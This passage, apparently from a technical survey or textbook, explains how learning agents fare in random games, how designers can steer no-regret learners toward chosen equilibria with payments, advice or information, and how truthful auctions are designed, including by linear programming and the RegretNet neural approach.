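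This result may be of limited use to a designer. It excludes games with no pure equilibrium, whose share tends to $1/e$, about 37%, as games get larger. Johnston and colleagues also expect the rule to take exponential time. Nor does the result do much to predict where play ends, because play can reach every pure equilibrium from any starting point that is not itself an equilibrium. By the formula they cite for the number of pure equilibria, about 42% of large games with at least one pure equilibrium have more than one.

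The number of players also matters. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) let the number of actions grow instead. In the limit, the connecting chains are missing from about 1.3% of three-player games with a pure equilibrium and from almost all two-player games with one.

The order in which players move can also determine whether they reach an equilibrium. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that in large random games with more than two players, best responses almost never reach an equilibrium if players take turns in a fixed rotation, because play gets caught in a cycle. If the next player is chosen at random, play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium when one exists. In two-player games the order makes no difference,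 and the chance of reaching an equilibrium is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ when each player has $m$ actions, or 25% for 50 actions.

### How often learning fails in random games

Best responses are a crude model of learning. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated players whose behaviour is closer to that of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action $i$ and updates it by

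$$Q_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i+u_i,\qquad x_i\propto e^{\beta Q_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy, $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting and $\beta$ is how strongly the player favours high scores. With $\alpha=0$ this is multiplicative weights with step $\beta$.

Galla and Farmer drew random two-player games with 50 actions each. Play settled when the players forgot quickly and the games were close to zero-sum. It cycled or became chaotic when the players had long memories and their payoffs were less strongly opposed. In the most extreme cases, an action could be popular for a while and then have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$. Galla and Farmer argue that an opponent couldn't learn to exploit chaos in so many dimensions, because forecasting it would take an unrealistic amount of data.

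Forgetting steadies play because it damps the overshoot. In the matching pennies example, forgetting about 14% of the scores in each round is enough to turn the spiral inward. But forgetting also changes where the players settle. At a resting point, $Q_i=u_i/\alpha$, so $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta u_i/\alpha}$, which is the smooth logit response of the previous section with noise $\tau=\alpha/\beta$. Forgetful learners therefore settle at a logit equilibrium, which may be far from any Nash equilibrium if they forget quickly.

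Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of settings in which play always converges to a single point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Play instead becomes chaotic if the players' interests conflict, or settles at one of many possible points if their interests agree.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) tested whether failure to converge depends on the learning rule. They ran six rules, including fictitious play and a rule whose players anticipate the opponent's next move, on 1,000 random two-player games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points per game. For all six rules, the share of a game's best responses that lie on cycles was a good predictor of how often learning failed to converge ($R^2$ above 0.75).

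Such cycles are common in large games. When the two players' payoffs are unrelated and each has 30 actions, 84% of games contain at least one cycle of best responses, and alternating best responses fail to settle about 70% of the time. Cycles are more common when the players compete. With a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle, even with just 10 actions each. The presence of cycles is a rough measure of whether learning will fail to settle, and it overstates failure for rules that can settle at mixed equilibria, such as fictitious play.

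These results seem to contradict those of Johnston and colleagues, who found that convergence is more likely with more players. The difference comes mostly from the learning rule. In Johnston and colleagues' model, players sometimes fail to move, at random, which breaks up cycles and lets the group keep changing strategies until it happens to reach a pure equilibrium, however long that takes. Players in Sanders and colleagues' model follow a smooth, deterministic rule, so they have no such randomness to break up cycles. This model is probably the better guide to programs that learn by small adjustments over a limited number of rounds.

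Neither body of work samples the games that designers create. Pangallo and colleagues admit that auctions or markets might have unusually few cycles, and say that it would then be worth finding out why. The reason may be that designers can choose rules that make the game a potential game or give every player a dominant action.

### What a designer can assume about learners

When players use no-regret learning, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria even if they never settle. This is often enough for a designer whose objective is an average over rounds, such as total payoff.

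Convergence of the average strategies isn't enough when the objective depends on what happens in particular rounds, such as the worst traffic jam of the year, or when the designer stops the learning and uses the final strategies. In round 15 of the matching pennies example, Beth could win 84% of the time against Anna's current strategy by always choosing Tails, but only 52% of the time against Anna's average strategy. In a zero-sum game, the designer should therefore use the average strategies or have the players learn with an optimistic rule.

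A designer can assume that play itself will reach a Nash equilibrium only if the game has a property that justifies it, such as dominant actions, or a potential function combined with small enough learning steps. Otherwise, the designer has to run the learning rules with the step sizes and order of moves that the agents actually use, and see what happens. The designer can also change the payoffs during play, since well-chosen payments can make learners converge when they otherwise would not.

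## Paying learning agents toward a chosen equilibrium

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a designer who can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and cannot change the rules of the game, forbid any action or impose fines. In the stag hunt, for example, the village could promise to compensate a hunter only if he hunts the stag alone. Unlike a subsidy, this promise costs the village nothing when both hunters play Stag.

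### Promises that cost nothing

If the village sets the compensation at 1 for each hunter, a hunter who plays Stag earns 1 whatever the other hunter does, while a hunter who plays Hare still earns 0.75. Stag is therefore dominant for both hunters.

The same promise works for any pure equilibrium of a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The designer promises to pay each player 1 for playing their part in the target equilibrium whenever at least one other player does not. If everyone else plays the target, playing along is a best response because the target is an equilibrium. If someone else deviates, a player who plays their part earns at least 1, and no other action can earn more than 1. Playing the target is therefore weakly dominant, and the designer pays nothing when everyone does so.

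Monderer and Tennenholtz also work out the lowest cost of inducing any other joint action $z$, assuming only that players avoid weakly dominated actions:

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{b}\,\big[u_i(b,z_{-i})-u_i(z)\big].$$

This is the sum of what the players could gain by deviating from $z$ one at a time, so it is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. To have Anna hunt the stag while Beth hunts hares, the village would have to pay Anna 0.75 and Beth 0.25 on every hunt. Finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard if the designer would accept any outcome from a list. A 2016 paper claimed that the problem is also in NP, but *Game Implementation* (2022) points out that nobody has proved this, since writing down the payments might take too many digits.

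Such promises work only if the players believe them, the designer can see what each player did, and the players do not share the proceeds. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6 and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, but if they share a provider, each earns half as much. To separate them, the designer promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different providers and the designer pays nothing.

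But if both chose the fast provider, they would earn 16 in total, including 10 from the designer, compared with a total of 10 under the intended choices. The first agent could pay the second 5 to agree to this, and both would be better off. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies such side payments between the owners of learning programs. The designer can remove this temptation by promising just over 1 to the first agent and just over 4 to the second. These smaller promises still make the same choices dominant, and the pair can then earn no more than about 8 by sharing a provider.

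### Steering players who learn

Having no regret is a weaker property than avoiding weakly dominated actions. If a hare were worth exactly 1, the village's promise would make Stag and Hare equally good in every round, and a learner would have no regret however often he hunted hares. Zhang and colleagues break such ties with a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target. In each round, player $i$ receives

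$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ plays the target and someone else does not,}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play the target.}\end{cases}$$

They call the task of choosing such payments over $T$ rounds the steering problem. The designer knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on each player's regret, but nothing else about how the players learn. Regret is measured on each player's payoff plus payment, with that sum rescaled to range from 0 to 1.

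Successful steering requires that the average payment each player receives and the directness gap both tend to zero as $T$ grows. The designer may keep offering large payments, because only those actually received count toward the average. The directness gap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurs and how often it would occur at the target. If the target is a single joint action, the gap is twice the share of rounds in which the players don't play that action. For example, if both hunters play Stag in 95% of rounds, the gap is 0.1.

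The proof that the payments work is short. With them, the target action earns a player at least $\alpha$ more than any other action in every round. Let $\delta_i$ be the share of rounds in which player $i$ departs from the target. Always playing the target would have earned the player at least $\alpha\delta_i$ more per round, so $\alpha\delta_i$ cannot exceed the player's average regret, which is at most $4R(T)/T$ once one undoes the rescaling. Adding this up over $n$ players gives

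$$\sum_i\delta_i\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

The players deviate from the target in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of rounds, so the directness gap is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. A player can receive the bonus $\alpha$ every round but receives compensation only when another player deviates, so the average payment is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$. A larger bonus makes the players comply sooner but costs more per round. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$ keeps both the directness gap and the average payment at or below $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

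For two players with $R(T)=\sqrt T$, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt T$.

| Rounds | Bound on the gap and on the average payment | Bound on total payments to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

The bound on the average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, while the bound on the total payment keeps growing. A hunter gains only 0.25 per round when both move from Hare to Stag, and the bound on the average payment stays above that for about 262,000 rounds.

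These figures allow for targets at which the players are indifferent between actions. The stag hunt is easier because the compensation alone makes Stag better by 0.25, so the village can set $\alpha$ to zero. By the same argument, each hunter then plays Hare in at most $8\sqrt T$ rounds and receives at most $8\sqrt T$ in total payments. After a million rounds that is 8,000, less than a twentieth of the general bound. A designer who can choose among good equilibria should therefore prefer one that players would lose a lot by leaving.

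### What vanishing payments cannot do

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total of payments is enough to steer every group of no-regret players to the chosen equilibrium. Their proof uses a coordination game with a bad equilibrium. In each round, the players add the designer's offers to the payoffs and check whether the bad equilibrium is still an equilibrium. If it is, they play it. If not, the designer must be offering more than 1/2 in total for some joint action, so they play that action and collect the payment. A budget of $B$ runs out after at most $2B$ such rounds, and the players play the bad equilibrium in all the others. Their regret stays within a bound proportional to $\sqrt T$.

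Real learners rarely behave this way. Suppose both hunters use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and start with a 1% chance of playing Stag, so that without payments they would end at Hare. With only the promised compensation, Stag pays 0.25 more than Hare in every round, which raises each hunter's log-odds of Stag by 0.025. They reach a 99% chance of Stag after about 370 rounds. By then each hunter has collected about 39 in compensation, and would collect only about 40 in total if the hunts went on forever. A fixed budget can therefore be enough for a particular learning rule, even though the impossibility result rules out a guarantee for all no-regret players.

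Games that unfold over several moves are harder to steer, because the designer may see only the moves players made and not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a stag hunt for $n$ hunters. Chance picks one of $n+1$ equally likely cases. In $n$ of them, one hunter is out alone and gets 1/2 for choosing Hare and nothing for Stag. In the remaining case, all the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one, and each gets 1 if all choose Stag and nothing otherwise. A hunter doesn't know which case he is in. It is an equilibrium for all the hunters to play Stag and also for all of them to play Hare, but they do better with Stag.

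If everyone is playing Hare, the designer could reward lone hunters who choose Stag, but would have to keep paying them after everyone had switched. The designer could instead compensate a hunter who opens the group hunt with Stag when the next hunter chooses Hare. This happens to any given hunter with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, while the hare he gives up is worth $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{n+1}$ on average. The compensation must therefore exceed $n/2$, so any fixed cap on payments is too low when there are enough hunters.

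Steering is still possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds $T$, like $T^{1/8}$. The directness gap then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. A designer who can see the players' full strategies, as a platform operator running their code might, can keep a constant cap and the faster rate.

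Payments alone also cannot steer players to every mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they differ, but a match harms a third party, so the designer's best equilibrium is for both to randomize evenly. If the players settle on a matching pair whenever one is an equilibrium, the designer has to offer payments large enough to make matching unattractive, and the players will keep collecting those payments.

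A mediator can solve this problem by recommending an action to each player. Players can then obey without randomizing themselves, and the payments can reward obedience as they rewarded Stag. With this advice, Zhang and colleagues can steer players to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a broad class that includes all Nash and correlated equilibria. The mediator doesn't have to choose the target beforehand. It can run a no-regret algorithm over possible recommendations, scoring each by the designer's objective minus a penalty for what players could gain by disobeying. The payments, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink like $T^{-1/6}$ if the mediator sees the players' full strategies.

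Zhang and colleagues tested steering with advice in four small games: three-player Kuhn poker (a simplified poker), a smuggling game with bribes, Battleship on two-by-two grids, and a contest between two drivers for passengers. The players learned by CFR+, a standard no-regret method for such games. The mediator paid nothing for the first ten rounds, then steered the players toward the best equilibrium, which a linear program had found. In every game, the players approached the objective's best value. In most cases, a payment cap of 8 or less was enough to reach the equilibrium exactly. Raising the cap sped up convergence but increased the payments.

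In these tests, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed cap and a bonus that they adjusted to the current gap, rather than the theorem's values, which they call "very extreme". The results suggest that steering can work much faster than the bounds imply, but the tests involve only one family of learners.

### Steering without knowing the players' payoffs

All of this assumes that the designer knows what the players want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) showed that a designer can learn this from no-regret players by varying the payments and watching how they respond. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of joint actions and as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision. The designer can learn only the differences between a player's payoffs from different actions, because nothing else affects the player's choices, but these differences are enough for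 steering.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) developed a faster version in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Suppose the village wants to know how much more Beth earns from Hare than from Stag when Anna plays Hare. The true difference is 0.75. The village keeps Anna playing Hare by paying her 2 each time she does, which outweighs any difference in her own payoffs. It then offers Beth a fixed payment for playing Stag over a block of rounds and counts how often she plays it. If she plays Stag in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment is probably larger than the difference. If she plays it in at most a quarter, the payment is probably smaller.

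A single test could fail if the village offered almost exactly 0.75, because Beth would be indifferent and might do anything. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore test two payments at each stage. At first, the village knows only that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and it offers 0.25 in one block and 0.75 in another. It may learn nothing from the second block, but Beth keeps hunting hares in the first, so the answer must be at least 0.2 after an allowance for error. The village then tries 0.4 and 0.8. One of the two payments is always far enough from the answer to give a clear result, and each stage narrows the range by at least a tenth.

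The blocks must be long, since a learner with little regret over many rounds can still behave oddly for a while. If each hunter's regret over $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt N$, each block in the first stage takes 9,216 rounds. Once the range narrows to 0.1, a block takes about 920,000 rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that no method can avoid the $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth in sequential games, and cite the same limit for games with a single move.

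Their full procedure uses about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds to learn payoffs, or about 31,600 out of a million. In the remaining rounds, the mediator steers, recommending actions based on its latest estimates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payments shrink like $T^{-1/8}$. These rates hold even if the mediator sees only realized play. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a mediator could find the best equilibrium while steering in that case.

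Yorulmaz and Başar tried the procedure on a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs and on two-player Kuhn poker. In the stag hunt, averaged over 20 runs, the players soon learned to obey the mediator. It started by recommending Stag and Hare about equally often, so the players first moved toward an even mixture. As the recommendations improved over tens of thousands of rounds, the players followed them to Stag. In poker, both gaps and the payments fell over 50,000 rounds after an unsettled start. These measurements cover only the steering rounds, not the payments made while learning. Larger games would also be difficult, because the mediator keeps a separate weight for every combination of the players' complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the game's size.

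The theorem makes a strong assumption about memory. Before each round the mediator shows every player a label, or context, and each player learns separately within each context. Players start afresh when they see a new label and resume where they left off when an old one returns. Without this assumption, Beth might enter a test with habits from thousands of earlier rounds, and we could infer little about her behaviour during the test from her regret over the whole history. A software company could build its agents to work this way, but people can't forget what they've learned whenever a label changes. Yorulmaz and Başar leave weaker assumptions to future work.

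### Using information instead of money

A mediator who knows something the players don't might steer them by choosing what to reveal. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who repeatedly decide whether to invest. The mediator knows whether conditions are good or bad and sends a public signal.

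Suppose that when both players invest, each earns 2 in good conditions and loses 3 in bad ones, and that good and bad conditions are equally likely. If both always invest, each loses 0.5 per round on average, while staying out earns nothing. Players who always invest would regret it no matter how the mediator words its signals, so no-regret players won't always invest. To keep them investing every round, the mediator would have to pay each of them at least 0.5 per round forever. This is the payment that Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives for an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, and adding information does not reduce it.

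Information alone can fail even when the target is a Bayes-correlated equilibrium, whereas advice combined with vanishing payments succeeds. Yorulmaz and colleagues find that information can still help in a more modest way. A single round of well-chosen signals before play begins can make the players more likely to start with the right action, which lowers the bound on the directness gap by a constant factor. With two actions and 95% confidence, raising the initial probability from 50% to 90% lowers the bound by about 28%. The gap still shrinks at the same rate, so the signals help mostly when the designer has little time.

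### Predicting how the players learn

The payment schemes so far work without any model of the players. A designer who can predict how players learn may be able to achieve more with smaller payments. In *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) estimate the learning rule from a short period of play, typically five observations, during which the designer makes small random changes to the payoffs. They fit a polynomial that predicts how the players' strategies will change. Because many polynomials would fit so few observations, they keep only those under which strategies remain valid probability distributions and players move toward actions that pay better.

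The designer then plans payments several steps ahead, weighing the distance from the target against the size of the payments. It carries out only the first step, observes the players again and replans. In matching pennies, where uncontrolled play cycles around the equilibrium, the method brought the players to the equilibrium. It also worked in rock-paper-scissors and the stag hunt, more reliably than two standard ways of fitting a model to the same scarce data. The designer must know the players' payoffs and observe their mixed strategies.

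*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) objects to the no-regret assumption because keeping regret low usually requires careful processing of the whole history, while people give too much weight to recent experience. The paper instead assumes that a player's next strategy depends only on the current strategies and payoffs. The designer has a list of possible learning rules and can simulate each one, but it has only one chance with the real players and cannot reset them. It cares about where the players end up after a fixed number of steps and how much it pays in total, rather than long-run averages.

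In one test, two players learned to play a stag hunt over 500 steps. The designer knew that their average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, but not which. The table shows how often the players ended within 0.01 of the goal and what the designer paid.

| Designer's strategy | Slow learners (0.7) | Fast learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Built for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
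| Infers the rate during play | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

A fairly small error in the assumed learning rate cut the success rate from 99% to 13%. Inferring the rate during play avoided most of that loss. The strategy built for slow learners succeeded almost every time with both slow and fast learners, so a designer who cares more about reliability than cost might assume the slower rate.

Huang and colleagues also tried ten players whose learning could slow down if the designer paid them too much. Each player was one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. The designer identified the types almost perfectly in 30 steps by choosing payments that revealed the differences between them, whereas random payments took more than 300. In another test, the players were neural networks hunting on a small grid, and the designer saw only their recent moves. With payments, they learned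 to chase the stag instead of the hares they hunted otherwise.

These methods require the true learning rule to be on the designer's list or close to the fitted polynomial. Zhang and colleagues' payments require neither, but they can cost more and take much longer.

### How much depends on the no-regret assumption

The steering theorems assume that the designer knows how fast regret falls, since this determines the bonus. Suppose the designer chooses $\alpha$ assuming that two players have regret $R(T)=\sqrt T$, but their regret is ten times as high. After a million rounds, the bound on the directness gap is 1.8 instead of 0.18. A bound of 1.8 guarantees almost nothing, since the gap can never exceed 2.

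The payments can also work for players the theorem doesn't cover. They make the target action better in every round, so a player who steadily shifts toward whatever pays more will end up playing it, even with a fixed step size or no memory of earlier rounds. The multiplicative-weights hunters are an example. Huang and colleagues prove a related result for a broad class of such rules. If every action starts with positive probability, suitable payments exist as long as the designer has enough time and can pay enough.

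The danger is that players who never stop making mistakes will keep triggering payments. A program that chooses at random between Stag and Hare in 5% of rounds will play Hare in at least 2.5% of them, and each time it does, the other hunter collects compensation if he played Stag.

Compensation works less well when hunters respond smoothly to payoffs, as in the logit model with noise $\tau=0.3$. The promised compensation makes Stag always better by 0.25, yet each hunter still plays Hare 30% of the time. The village pays each hunter an average of 0.21 per round, or 0.42 in total, for as long as the hunts continue. The expected catch rises only from 1.37 to 1.43, because a hunter now often goes after the stag alone. Before relying on compensation, a designer should check how often players pass up an action that is clearly better for them.

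## Designing auctions in which honest bidding is the best strategy

Steering payments depend on how the players learn. A designer can avoid much of that dependence by choosing rules that give each player a weakly dominant action. Researchers have taken this approach furthest with auctions. In the standard model, each bidder has a private value for the item, which is the most they would pay. Only the bidder knows this value, and the designer knows only the probability distribution that the values come from. A bidder's payoff is the value of what they win minus what they pay.

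### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Anna values the item at 0.9, and let $p$ be the highest bid from anyone else. If she wins, she pays $p$ regardless of her own bid, so her bid determines only whether she wins. She wants to win when $p$ is below 0.9 and lose when it is above, and a bid of 0.9 achieves that. A higher bid changes the result only when $p$ lies between 0.9 and her bid, and she then pays more than the item is worth to her. A lower bid changes the result only when $p$ lies between her bid and 0.9, and she then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 0.9 is therefore weakly dominant.

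In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, Anna has to guess what the others will do. If her value and Beth's are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each bidding half her value is an equilibrium. Finding that equilibrium takes a calculation even in this simple case, and the designer has to trust that both bidders will reach it.

Weak dominance doesn't exclude other equilibria. Suppose Beth values the item at 0.4, Anna bids 0 and Beth bids 1. Beth wins and pays nothing. Anna could win only by bidding more than 1, and she would then pay 1 for an item worth 0.9 to her. Neither gains by changing her bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the item goes to the bidder who values it less and the seller earns 0 instead of 0.4. If they repeat these bids in every round, neither has any learning regret, so a no-regret guarantee doesn't exclude this outcome.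 The second-price auction therefore implements the efficient outcome only partially. Designers usually ignore the bad equilibrium because both bids are weakly dominated. If Anna bid honestly, for instance, Beth's bid of 1 would make her pay 0.9 for the item, a loss of 0.5.

### The revelation principle

An auction is incentive compatible if bidding one's true value is optimal. In the dominant-strategy version, this must hold whatever the others bid. Write $u_i(v_i;b)$ for the payoff of a bidder with value $v_i$ when the bids are $b$. The condition is

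$$u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,b_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(v_i;(b_i,b_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for every } i,\ v_i,\ b_i \text{ and } b_{-i}.$$

In the weaker Bayesian version, honest bidding only has to be best on average, when the other bidders are honest and their values follow the known distribution. The stronger, dominant-strategy version gives bidders a reason to be honest even if they have the distribution wrong or their rivals bid irrationally. In the rest of this section, "truthful" means the dominant-strategy version.

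The revelation principle shows that no auction in which people bid strategically can do better than the best honest one. Conitzer and Sandholm explain this in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* by placing an interface layer between the bidders and the original auction. In the first-price example, the interface asks each bidder for a value and submits half of it as a bid. If Beth reports honestly, Anna can do no better than report honestly too, because the interface already submits the bid she would have chosen. The winner and the price are the same as in the original auction. The same construction works for any set of rules and any equilibrium of them.

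The principle reproduces one equilibrium of the original auction and does not remove the others. If that equilibrium depended on what bidders expected of each other, as in the first-price auction, honest bidding is the best strategy in the new auction only in the Bayesian sense.

Incentive compatibility helps automated design mainly by replacing the equilibrium constraint with a list of inequalities that the designer can write down in advance. The designer can then draw values at random, feed them to the auction as bids and compute the revenue without calculating an equilibrium.

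### What a reserve price adds

Even a simple change to a truthful auction can raise revenue considerably. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price in a second-price auction is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. If the seller sets a reserve price of 0.5, the least they will accept, honest bidding is still the best strategy because the reserve works like another rival bid.

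Both values fall below 0.5 in a quarter of auctions, and the item stays unsold. In half of them exactly one value is above 0.5, and that bidder pays 0.5. In the remaining quarter both are above 0.5, and the lower one averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac23=\tfrac5{12}\approx 0.417,$$

a quarter more than without the reserve. For a general reserve $r$, revenue is $\tfrac13+r^2-\tfrac43r^3$, which is highest at $r=0.5$. The seller pays for this by sometimes keeping an item that both bidders want.

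Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item in 1981, and in this example it is the second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. The problem is much harder with several items. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) note in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* that with more than one bidder, formulas for the best truthful auction exist only for very restricted cases, such as two items that each have two possible values. Selling two items separately, each with a reserve of 0.5, earns $5/6\approx0.833$ from two bidders with uniform values, but nobody knows the maximum. This case has become a standard test for computer methods of designing auctions.

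### Automated mechanism design

Conitzer and Sandholm's case-by-case approach has two advantages over a general formula. A program can use details of the case at hand, and it can find a rule that works well for that case even when theorems rule out one that works well for every possible set of preferences.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes $o$, and each agent $i$ has finitely many possible types $t_i$, where a type specifies the agent's preferences. The designer chooses $p(o\mid t)$, the probability of each outcome for each combination of reported types $t$. If $P(t)$ is the probability of that combination and $W(t,o)$ is the outcome's worth to the designer, the problem is

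$$\max_p\;\sum_t P(t)\sum_o p(o\mid t)\,W(t,o)$$

subject to

$$\sum_o p(o\mid t)\,u_i(t_i,o)\;\ge\;\sum_o p(o\mid t_i',t_{-i})\,u_i(t_i,o)\quad\text{for every } i,\ t \text{ and } t_i'.$$

The objective and constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so the design problem is a linear program. For a fixed number of agents, a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of types and outcomes.

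If the designer cannot randomize, each probability has to be 0 or 1, and the program is no longer linear. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that without payments, finding the best deterministic rule is NP-complete even for two agents. This holds for both versions of incentive compatibility.

Randomizing can also improve the result. In an example from the same paper, a designer wants to maximize total payoff and cannot use payments. Anna has two equally likely types, and Beth has one.

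| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna, type 1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Anna, type 2** | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Beth** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ideally the designer would choose Z for type 1 and X for type 2, for an average total of 6. But Anna would get 0 as type 1 and could get 1 by claiming to be type 2. The best deterministic rule that gives Anna no reason to lie chooses Y for type 1 and X for type 2, for an average total of 5. If the designer instead tosses a coin between Y and Z for type 1, Anna gets 1 on average by being honest, the same as by lying. The expected total for type 1 rises from 2 to 3, and the overall average rises to 5.5.

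Payments can make the deterministic problem easy. In *Open problem*, a note he first prepared in 2015, Conitzer (2026) points out that a designer who maximizes total value and doesn't care where the payments go can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. VCG generalizes the second-price auction. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that their presence causes the others. The note leaves open whether a polynomial-time method exists when the rule must be deterministic and truthful, the payments must sum to zero, and no agent may end up worse off for taking part.

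The linear program's weakness is its size. With $n$ bidders, $m$ items and $k$ possible values per item, there are $k^{nm}$ combinations of values. Two bidders, three items and five values give 15,625 combinations, which means about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports that solving this program took 69 hours, and that the program for a finer grid didn't finish in a week. The solution also performed poorly when values could fall between the grid points. After each bid was rounded to the grid, bidders could gain an average of 0.019 by lying, and the auction sometimes charged honest bidders more than their items were worth to them.

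### RegretNet

Dütting and colleagues replaced the table of probabilities with neural networks, which can handle any bid between 0 and 1. Their system, RegretNet, consists of two networks that each take every bidder's bid for every item as input.

The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. A final step rescales these probabilities so that, for each item, they and the probability that it stays unsold sum to 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the expected value of their allocation, calculated from their bids. This guarantees that no item is sold twice and no honest bidder pays more than the expected value of what they receive.

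Nothing in the networks guarantees truthfulness, so training has to encourage it. For each bidder, the training program looks for the most profitable lie. The misreport gain is

$$g_i(v)=\max_{b_i}\;u_i\big(v_i;(b_i,v_{-i})\big)-u_i(v_i;v).$$

A bidder's misreport gain is the most she could gain in a single auction by misreporting her value while the other bids stay fixed. Auction papers call this ex-post regret, which differs from learning regret, a comparison of strategies over many rounds. Suppose Anna's value is 0.9 and Beth bids her own value of 0.4 in a first-price auction. If Anna bids honestly, she wins but pays her full value and earns nothing. A bid just above 0.4 would earn her almost 0.5, so her misreport gain is 0.5. An auction is truthful if this gain is zero for every bidder and every set of values.

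The program searches for a good lie by gradient ascent. It starts from some bid and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+\gamma\,\nabla_{b_i}u_i\big(v_i;(b_i,v_{-i})\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. After 25 such steps, the program adjusts the networks to reduce

$$-\text{revenue}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\bar g_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i\bar g_i\Big)^2,$$

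where $\bar g_i$ is bidder $i$'s average gain over a batch of sampled values. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ act as prices on dishonesty. Every hundred batches, each $\lambda_i$ rises by $\rho\bar g_i$, so the penalty keeps growing for as long as lying pays. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. Early in training the networks mostly learn to raise revenue, and later they mostly learn to remove the gains from lying.

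Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 sets of values and tested on 10,000 new ones. In testing, they searched much more thoroughly for profitable misreports, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting bids. With two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best of the earlier truthful designs they tried, and bidders could gain less than 0.001 on average by misreporting. With two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about 9 hours and kept this gain below 0.001, while the linear program took 69 hours and left a gain of 0.019.

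Even if bidders gain little on average by lying, some doubt remains about the revenue. For one bidder and two items, the best truthful auction is known to earn 0.550, but RegretNet earned 0.554. It could exceed the maximum only because it was not quite truthful. The revenue figures also assume that everyone bids honestly, so they may not hold if bidders lie to capture the remaining gains.

*Automated Mechanism Design* (a survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues) adds that a tiny incentive to lie can change bids substantially, and that the average gain from lying can be small even when rare types of bidder could gain a lot. If one bidder in a thousand could gain 0.5 by lying and the rest nothing, the average gain would be only 0.0005.

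### How much bidders could really gain by lying

The misreport gain is the most a bidder could gain from any possible lie, but a search tries only some lies. The measured gain can therefore never exceed the true one, as Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, so a weak search makes an auction look more truthful than it is.

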